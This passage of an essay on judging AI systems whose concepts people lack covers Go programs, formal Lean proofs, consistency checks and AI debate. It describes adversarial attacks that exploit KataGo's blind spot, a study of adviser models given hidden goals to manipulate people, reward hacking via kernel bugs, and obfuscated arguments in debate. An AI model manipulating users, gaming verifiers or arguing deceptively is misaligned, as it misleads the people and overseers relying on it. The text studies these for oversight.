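The philosopher John Hardwig opened *Epistemic dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) explains that Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them himself, but that the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to do so for all of them. Someone who refused to defer would therefore have to give up most of what they know.

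Hardwig accepted that people can gain knowledge by deferring to experts, but he called this reliance blind. Goldman (2001) thinks in *Experts* that this goes too far. Novices usually lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but they may have other grounds for thinking those reasons are good. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you should stop believing the descriptions, even if you still haven't looked at the traffic.

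Goldman asks how novices can choose between two experts who disagree when they don't have time to become experts themselves. A spectator with no knowledge of Go was in that position at move 37, because AlphaGo rated the move highly but the commentators doubted it.

AlphaGo may not count as an expert. By Goldman's definition, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject, more than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. AlphaGo probably qualifies if a value network's estimates count as beliefs. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that accurate AI systems aren't experts, because expertise requires understanding. They would reserve the term for a person and an AI system working well together. The distinction matters little to a spectator who only wants to know whether the move is good. It matters more to an evaluator who hopes that a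 human partner will supply the understanding, because nobody can do that for a concept no human holds.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices often can't follow an expert's argument, but they can see how it fares in a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman also considers speed and smoothness, but warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much. Unlike AlphaGo, which offered no arguments, a chatbot can answer every objection quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right. These signs are therefore weaker evidence from a chatbot than from a person, and weaker still if its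 developers trained it to win trust.

Agreement from other experts is harder to weigh than it looks. Let H be the claim that an action is good. If an expert X endorses H, the odds that H is true go up by a factor of

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

which compares how often X would endorse a true claim and a false one. If a second expert Y agrees, the odds go up by a further factor of

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

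Suppose Y is a devoted follower who repeats whatever X says. Y is then certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman shows that the same is true of someone who follows X only 40% of the time, provided they are as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement counts only if Y would sometimes catch X's mistakes. Y could do this by working from separate evidence or by checking X's reasons for flaws that X had missed.

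This helps to explain why the professionals' doubts about move 37 were such weak evidence against it. They had all learned the same rule about shoulder hits from childhood, so each additional professional who cited it added little. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so its later favorable evaluation of the move was more independent.

Ratings of expertise include degrees, licences and the opinions of people who know the field. Goldman treats these ratings as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. This puts a system with a new concept at a disadvantage. For example, a teacher grading AlphaGo's move 37 by the usual rules would have marked it down. Professionals could still rate AlphaGo's overall strength, but they based that rating largely on its wins.

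Evaluators can investigate an expert's interests without understanding the subject. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared studies of new cancer drugs by funding source. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Similarly, an evaluator can ask what an AI adviser's training rewarded and who profits from its advice. AlphaGo passes this test easily because its training rewarded only wins.

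An adviser can pass the test and still be wrong. In the earlier invented example, ruling out manipulation completely would raise the chance of insight only from 60% to 67%.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence for judging their expertise. It is also the kind of evidence best suited to an evaluator who lacks the expert's concepts. Few people can work out today whether a solar eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy. Luck is an unlikely explanation when each question has many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines will cure a patient.

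Anyone who knows the rules of Go can check who won a game, so people who couldn't judge AlphaGo's moves could still check its record. Track records are easier to check for AI advisers than for human experts. Goldman points out that a juror can't leave the court to look up an expert witness's past successes. A developer, however, can test an AI system on thousands of questions with known answers before relying on it.

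One objection to Goldman is that using these kinds of evidence well itself requires expertise. For track records, the objection is strongest when the new case is unusual. A track record supports a new verdict only if the new case resembles the old ones in relevant ways, and an evaluator who lacks the concept may not know which similarities are relevant.

### When intuition deserves trust

Experts often reach verdicts they can't explain, even to themselves. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered when to trust such verdicts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what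 will happen, and the expert has had a good chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

Chess players meet both conditions, while people who pick individual stocks or forecast politics years ahead generally don't. Go players probably meet them too, because the rules never change, professionals play thousands of games, and they find out who won within hours.

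Yet the professionals' first reaction to move 37 was wrong. The two conditions can explain this mistake if we apply them to a kind of move instead of a whole game. Professionals avoided fifth-line shoulder hits, so they had hardly any feedback on them. They could judge by intuition which familiar moves work, and could recognize that this move was unfamiliar, but they had little basis for calling it bad. Fan Hui was an exception, because he had seen how some unusual moves turn out in his games against AlphaGo.

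AlphaGo's value network also resembles a trained intuition, because it evaluates a position without giving reasons. Its training met both conditions, with 30 million games and a clear result for each. But it too could learn only from positions that came up in those games, and its evaluation of the position after Lee's move 78 was wrong.

### How a weaker program beats a superhuman one

Move 79 might have come from a flaw in an early program that later programs no longer had. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

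The adversary trained against a fixed version of KataGo rather than copies of itself, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it began to win consistently, the researchers replaced its opponent with a stronger version. The adversary first learned to make KataGo end games too early, a trick that works only under the scoring rules computers use. The researchers blocked this with a simple patch and kept training. The adversary then found a deeper weakness. KataGo wrongly rates large groups of stones that connect in a ring as almost impossible to capture.

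The table shows how often the adversary won by exploiting this. Simulations are the lines of play that KataGo explored before each move.

| Strength of KataGo | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top European professional | None | 100% |
| Superhuman | 4,096 | 96% |
| Strongly superhuman | 10 million | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations per move, and training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games even with 10 million simulations per move.

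Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, studied the adversary's games, learned the strategy and repeatedly beat superhuman versions of KataGo without a computer's help. A person can therefore understand the weakness, although nobody had noticed it in years of watching KataGo play. The positions that expose it rarely arise in human games.

By July 2023, neither the team nor KataGo's lead developer, David Wu, had fixed the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the problem, training it against a succession of new adversaries, and building a program with a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained adversary, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the old one. Go is a favourable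 setting for such defences because its rules are fixed and its programs are far stronger than people. A general-purpose AI adviser would probably be harder to protect.

### Shin Jin-seo's series against KataGo

A human professional has since beaten KataGo in a public series, though not on equal terms. Shin Jin-seo played it in Seoul in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours of thinking time per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he thought.

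*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, and took the series 2–1. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and that he did it with two handicap stones. PC Gamer's broader claim that he was the first human to defeat KataGo is incorrect, because Pelrine had done so in 2022.

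Shin's result was still impressive. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), KataGo had won overwhelmingly when it gave other professionals the same head start, and few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the series. The same report puts his chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%. If that figure came from a Go program, as such figures usually do, it was presumably based on much stronger play than people manage, since Shin had lost the first game from the same head start. An AI system's estimate can be wrong for the person using it even if it is right for the players the system trained with.

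The series also shows human players deferring to the program during play. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program starts a fight, or ignores a group of its own that looks unsafe, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. Top players therefore tend to avoid fights. Shin also avoided them, and 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his win to securing territory instead.

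When KataGo leaves a threat unanswered, it has usually accounted for the danger, so a player who trusts it will usually be right. But when it leaves a threat to a ring of stones unanswered, it has evaluated the threat incorrectly. Pelrine won by acting on what he knew about that kind of position, where most players would have trusted KataGo's record.

### What a record leaves out

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a good record can hide a bad weakness. Suppose a program chooses well in 99% of ordinary positions but in only 10% of positions of one rare type, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the positions it meets. Its overall success rate is

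0.9999 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.10 ≈ 98.99%

Without the weakness, the rate would be 99%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. But if an opponent could steer every game into the rare type, the program would choose well only 10% of the time.

A strong system's rare types of mistakes can matter even when no opponent is trying to exploit them. A system that acts on a new concept will tend to leave the situations people have seen before, and its track record in the new ones may be thin. Its overall record still raises the probability that a strange action is good, because a strong system makes fewer mistakes of most kinds, but that record can't rule out that this particular action is one of the rare mistakes.

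Evaluators can keep a separate record of how a system's strange actions turn out. That record would be more relevant than the system's overall record, but much shorter. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, but the moves that struck commentators as mistakes had more mixed results. An evaluator who counted only those moves would have been much less confident that the next such move was good than one who counted wins.

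Searching for failures, as Gleave and colleagues did, gives evaluators information they wouldn't get by waiting for failures to occur. If a determined search finds none, the track record deserves more trust, although a later adversary may still find one.

Goldman suggests that novices can extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts train. Evaluators may be tempted to do the same with AI when a developer presents a new model as the successor of one with a good record. But students may inherit their teacher's mistakes as well as their knowledge, and a successor model may also have learned new strategies that the old record doesn't cover.

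### Deferring to other AI judges

When no human has the concept, another AI system might. Agreement between AI systems is useful for the reason Goldman gives, that one may catch the other's mistakes, so it adds little when neither is likely to do so.

Separately trained Go programs can share a blind spot. If KataGo rates a ring of stones as safe, a matching rating from Leela Zero adds little support. Gleave and colleagues took the adversary they had trained against KataGo and, without further training, set it against two other superhuman programs. It beat Leela Zero in 6% of games and ELF OpenGo in 4%. These rates are low, but the best human players would struggle to win even 1%. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by himself.

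Language models share mistakes too. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Developers tend to train them using much the same text and methods. If the trend continues, a second opinion from another model will be least useful for the most capable systems, which people find hardest to check.

A second judge's approval can add much less evidence when the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose again that a strange action starts with a 60% chance of being good, and that a judge endorses 70% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. The judge's approval raises the chance to 91%. If a second judge of the same quality makes its mistakes independently, its approval raises the chance to 99%. But if the second judge agrees with 80% of the first judge's correct approvals and 60% of its mistaken ones, its approval multiplies the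 odds by only 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33, which raises the chance to 93%.

An AI judge can also watch for manipulation without judging the action itself. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a language model that reads a conversation between a person and an AI adviser. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden can send the person a private warning. It can't block the adviser's messages or see its hidden reasoning, and the person can ignore the warning.

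The researchers recruited 120 people online and randomly gave half the conditions a warden. Each person made four decisions with an AI adviser's help:

- which of two candidates to hire
- how much access to their files to give a coding assistant
- whether to present a bold or a safe business strategy to a board
- which of three funds to invest in

In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the weaker candidate or a fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two, it tried to help. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

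Manipulative advisers got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Their success rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios and by 19 points in hiring, where the drop wasn't statistically significant. The warden also made people more wary of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points on average.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common manipulation is. Let q be the share of advisers that manipulate, and suppose that giving in to a manipulator does as much harm as rejecting good advice. The warden then helps on balance when

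35.0 · q > 8.6 · (1 − q)

which means when q is above about 20%. If giving in to a manipulator does ten times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 2.4%. The true cost may be lower than 8.6 points suggests, because people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it specific files or pasted text instead.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with language models in place of the people. In the main comparison, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one, but honest advisers' success also fell by 14.8 points. If a manipulator's success and an honest adviser's failure are equally harmful, manipulators would have to make up about 40% of advisers before wardens did more good than harm. The warden's capability made surprisingly little difference. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of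 the time against wardens no more capable than the model they were protecting, and 10.8% against wardens as capable as the manipulator. The simulations are a rough guide at best, since no single model predicted people's decisions well.

These results are encouraging for evaluators supervising a system stronger than any judge they trust. But none of the four decisions in the human study required a concept that the participants or the warden lacked. The candidates' profiles and the funds' payoffs were available, so a weaker model could notice when an adviser was arguing against the evidence. An honest adviser recommending something like move 37 would also seem to be arguing against the evidence.

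The warden already made this mistake with familiar ideas. In the hiring scenario, it too often mistook honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice. In the investment scenario, it treated honest advisers' interest in the best average return as possible manipulation, and encouraged some people to focus on avoiding the worst case. If a warden warned against unfamiliar insights as often as against manipulation, its warnings would no longer help people tell the two apart.

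## Checks that need no grasp of the concept

Evaluators can sometimes check an answer without understanding the reasoning behind it. A person who knows the rules of sudoku can check a completed grid in a minute, even if they couldn't have solved it. If an AI system's proposals came with something equally easy to check, evaluators wouldn't have to trust the system, its track record or a second AI judge. Formal proofs come closest to this. Tests for contradictions are weaker but suit more kinds of question. Debates between AI systems could in theory cover even more, but they depend on a judge who decides well.

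### How a computer checks a proof

A certificate is an object that a machine can check without information about how its author found it. In mathematics, a certificate can be a proof written in a language, such as Lean, that is precise enough for a program to check every step.

Lean treats a proof as an expression, a little like a formula in a spreadsheet, and treats the statement it proves as the expression's type. Suppose an author has already proved P and "P implies Q", and now wants to prove Q. In Lean, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q, so the author applies this function to the proof of P. A small program called the kernel then checks the result:

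1. It looks up the function and finds that the input must be a proof of P.
2. It looks up the input and confirms that it is a proof of P.
3. It works out that the output is a proof of Q.
4. It compares Q with the statement the author set out to prove, and accepts the proof only if they match.

The kernel checks every step of a proof by a fixed set of rules, however long the proof is. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that authors can use programs of any complexity to search for a proof, because the kernel checks the result. A bug in the search may prevent it from finding a proof, but it can't make an invalid proof valid. For the same reason, evaluators can use a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

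The kernel can also have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by shipping four more kernels, as Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that nobody can use it to prove a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory contains none. A faulty compiler could still make con-leche go wrong, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault.

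The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out four levels of checking, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it catches | What evaluators still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's editor marks the theorem as proved | Gaps in the proof of that theorem | The formal statement, and the honesty and care of those who wrote the imported code |
| A command lists the proof's assumptions | Gaps and extra assumptions in anything the proof relies on | The formal statement, and the honesty of those authors |
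| A separate tool runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Simple attempts to bypass the kernel | The formal statement, and that no author is a very cunning attacker |
| A tool compares the proof with a trusted copy of the statement and runs several kernels, away from code that could interfere | Deliberate attacks | The trusted statement, Lean's logic, the tool, its isolation from harmful code, and that the kernels don't all share a bug |

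The reference recommends the last level for high-risk cases, including proofs by unaligned AI. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might learn to look for a bug in the kernel instead of a proof, which would be reward hacking. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, calls this worry theoretical in *Riemann con leche* and has not seen an AI agent try it unless told to.

In November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

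### The Unique Games proof

A month earlier, an AI proof that settled the Unique Games Conjecture had given experts an experience much like move 37. The computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed the conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes as a claim about how hard it can be to satisfy many constraints at once, even approximately.

In this kind of puzzle, you colour a set of dots, some of which are joined in pairs by lines. Each line has a rule that fixes the colour of one dot once you know the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by trying each colour for one dot and following the lines. The conjecture is about puzzles where a few rules may have to fail. It holds that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) to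 tell a puzzle in which some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring satisfies more than 1%. The conjecture also covers any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, in a collection of 722 papers. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband Aaronson (2026), includes the text messages she sent him that night. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called the code "some alien craziness", and it was different from the two codes she named for comparison. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. The paper cited earlier work without discussing why it could use that work despite known impossibility results.

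Moshkovitz was better placed to judge this proof than almost anyone, and her first reaction was close to the commentators' reaction to move 37. The commentators had to wait for the game to unfold, but the proof came with a Lean certificate, so mathematicians could know that the conjecture was true before they could explain why the proof worked. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the new proofs.

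The certificate takes up 475 files. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, reports that it covers the full conjecture and also proves from scratch several older theorems it relies on. The study briefly describes the strange code. The code reads a short answer off a longer string of bits, and a test adds random noise to the string. The noise rarely changes the answer, but it disturbs complicated patterns in the string often enough that the proof can mostly ignore them. This new idea lets an existing theorem deal with the simple patterns that remain.

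A certificate can easily meet the 99% standard that two agreeing programs narrowly missed in the earlier calculation, and nobody needs to know anything about codes.

### Reading the statement

People still have to check that the certificate proves the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. It defines the theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this definition, but the claim is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

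Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, any claim about all whole numbers that are both above 5 and below 3 is true, because there are no such numbers. If a faulty definition created an impossible condition like that, a kernel would correctly accept a proof of a worthless theorem.

A certificate can also prove less than its readers assume. About 290 of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, but in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that. The papers without Lean code carry the more ordinary risk of a mistake in the proof, and three have already been retracted because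 of a sign error.

Some statements take a lot of reading to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on definitions that fill about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. When the post appeared in November 2026, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are correct is that the proof succeeded, since most mistakes in the list of building blocks would have made the theorem false.

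Reading a statement is still far easier than reading a proof. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* describes a game that Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor used to teach colleagues. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and then tried to find it.

To understand the statement of the Unique Games Conjecture, readers need to know what a constraint puzzle is and what NP-hard means. They don't need to know about the new code, because it appears only in the proof. Certificates work well for evaluators who lack the AI system's new concept when the system uses it to reach a conclusion that they can state in familiar terms. If the conclusion itself contains the new concept, evaluators have to understand the concept's definition before the certificate is useful to them.

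Even familiar concepts can be defined incorrectly when no trusted library defines them. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), a paper on how long certain proofs must be, includes a Lean version that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote. The paper's author inspected the definitions but still warns that they could contain errors.

### Does the certificate cover the explanation?

OpenAI announced a proof that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, become infinite in a finite time. The proof came as an article in English with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the article's argument. They also prove that no general procedure can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical English, because the task is harder than any problem a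 computer can solve.

This is a good reason not to trust the article's argument, but it doesn't undermine the theorem, as long as the formal statement is right. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who all have experience with formal proof, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that they have little doubt the solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Similarly, a certificate might establish that an AI system's action meets some requirement even though the explanation that comes with the action is wrong.

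A mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority. To know that a theorem is true, in this view, you have to study its proof and convince yourself. Anyone who accepts a certificate does defer, but to a small checking program that many people have examined and that has no stake in the result, rather than to the system that produced the proof. They can also run the check again, if they have the equipment. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

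Avigad and colleagues complain instead that correctness is often not what mathematicians most want from a proof. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic's system verified it, and they think the code will probably have little lasting value because people can't build on it. Readers can also learn from a proof which methods to try next and whether the result has a more general form. Moshkovitz still suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture has another proof based on a more natural code, but she can't find out from the certificate whether it does.

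STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules because of AI. Its *Explaining the New Policies* reports that AI has made it much easier for authors to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. For the 2027 conference, each submission must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work, and nobody may submit more than five papers. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

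In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) expects that people will eventually understand the new proofs and produce clearer versions. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow has already had Claude write a more readable account of the Unique Games proof.

### Looking for contradictions

Outside mathematics and programming, most answers can't be formally proved. Evaluators can still ask an AI system several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. If two answers contradict each other, evaluators know that at least one is wrong, even if they can't tell which.

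Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for systems whose answers people can't judge directly. They looked for contradictions in three areas:

- **Chess.** Some positions are equivalent, such as a board without pawns and its mirror image. A superhuman chess engine sometimes favoured White in one version and Black in the other.
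- **Forecasting.** GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get worse for a time and then improve, although a record can only improve.
- **Law.** A language model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

The size of a contradiction also puts a lower limit on the size of the error. Let a be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, b the probability it gives to the event not happening, and p the correct probability. Then

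|a − p| + |b − (1 − p)| ≥ |a + b − 1|

If the forecaster answers 70% and 50%, the right-hand side is 0.2. The two errors add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one is 10 points or more. Evaluators can work this out years before they learn whether the event happens.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed the idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which measures a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. A trader could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on each party for $1.20 in total, and would pay out at most $1. Among the forecasters the researchers compared, those with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate.

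Passing these tests doesn't prove that an answer is right. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself when asked the opposite question, but its forecasts are useless. A Go teacher who rejects every fifth-line shoulder hit will give the same verdict on a board and its mirror image, but would have been wrong about move 37 on both.

Another test might expose such a mistake by having a program play out the moves it considers best for both sides, since its estimate shouldn't change much as it does so. Playing the position forward might have revealed AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 sooner, but only if AlphaGo had predicted Lee's replies.

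Evaluators who lack a concept can also see a contradiction where there is none. If a program accepted one fifth-line shoulder hit and rejected another, an evaluator who noticed only the line would think it had treated identical cases differently. Consistency tests are therefore more reliable when the rule connecting the answers comes from logic or the rules of the game than when it comes from the evaluators' own idea of which cases are alike.

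### Two systems and a weaker judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped a judge could decide questions too hard to answer alone, because each system would have a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

The theory starts from the same idea as a certificate. If an AI system claims that a set of conditions can all hold at once, it can show the judge one case in which they do. But a claim such as "White can force a win" has no obvious certificate of this kind, because it has to hold against every possible reply. A second system can look for the reply that refutes it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the condition for an answer y to a question x as

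∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, …) = true

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the arguments the two debaters make in turn, and v is the judge's verdict on the whole transcript. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". So y is correct if the first debater can open with some argument and then answer every reply from the second debater so that the judge ends up accepting y.

Irving and colleagues proved that a debate between two perfect debaters, with enough rounds, could in principle let a judge settle any problem in the class PSPACE. The judge must be able to check one transcript quickly, but doesn't need to be able to solve anything that takes a long time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so would take longer than the age of the universe.

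In Go, for example, two perfect players could settle whether move 37 keeps a winning position by playing a single game from there. The judge would only have to count the score at the end. Real programs aren't perfect, so one game between them would be much weaker evidence.

### Arguments too long to refute

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people.

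For example, suppose a dishonest debater multiplies a 100-digit prime number that ends in 3 by another that ends in 7. The debater tells the judge that the product has no prime factor ending in 7, and supports this by dividing the possible factors into a lower and an upper half and claiming that neither half contains such a factor. The honest debater has to say which half of the claim is false, and the debate continues with that half. After about 330 rounds, a single number is left and the judge can check it by division. But the honest debater has to choose the correct half every time, which requires factoring the product. Factoring it is far harder than multiplying two primes, so a dishonest debater can beat an equally capable opponent. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because some of them are correct.

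Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor ending in 7. If the estimator gives each of these claims a 99.9% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that they are all true is

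0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the estimator has good reason to doubt the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is.

However, a correct argument of this form would get the same 37%. The difference between 99.9% and 100% is too small to challenge in any one range, but over 1,000 ranges it determines the answer. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. If an argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

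### Learning from the judge's verdicts

These results apply to debaters who already know how to argue well. Lechner and colleagues ask whether AI systems could learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts alone. They suspect that AI's advantage over people will come less from computing power than from knowledge of the world that people lack, which would leave human judges without some of the concepts the AI uses.

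In their model, the proposer suggests an answer and argues for it, the responder replies, and the judge announces a verdict. Neither debater ever sees the correct answer or knows in advance how the judge decides. A simple example shows how learning can fail. Every round poses the same question, which has two possible answers, and the proposer can make either a strong argument or a weak one. The judge gives the correct answer whatever the responder says if the argument is strong, but agrees with the responder if it is weak.

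The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and keeps them for as long as they win. There is a 1 in 4 chance that it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and if the responder always concedes, it then wins every round and never changes them. If the responder always disagrees, the proposer loses with every combination except the correct answer and the strong argument, which it finds after an average of 1.5 losses.

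A responder might concede because of how it is scored in training. If the score counts every defeat and considers only the worst case, all strategies score the same, because none can beat a proposer who is always right. Lechner and colleagues would instead count only the defeats the responder could have avoided. This fixes the example, but in another of their examples, opponents trained this way can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

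The paper's most worrying result for evaluators who lack a concept is that each wrong verdict from a judge can cause more than one wrong answer. In one set of problems, cooperating debaters with a reliable judge make fewer than 9 mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge gets an average of k rounds wrong, no strategy can guarantee fewer than 1.5k mistakes on average. In harder problems, where the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate can fall to about that of the labels.

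The worst cases that the researchers constructed show that an occasional mistake by the judge can do lasting damage, though real debates may not go this badly. A judge who lacks a concept is also likely to make the same mistake repeatedly.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments with people have been more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about a story they couldn't read. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. When they heard only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, they were right 74% of the time.

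In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed public claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single AI system.

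In the experiments with stories, judges lacked information that a well-chosen quotation could supply, and they needed no new concept to understand the quotation. A debate about move 37 would have been harder to judge, because the professionals in Seoul already knew the arguments about territory and influence but lacked a way to weigh them.

### Which decisions allow such checks?

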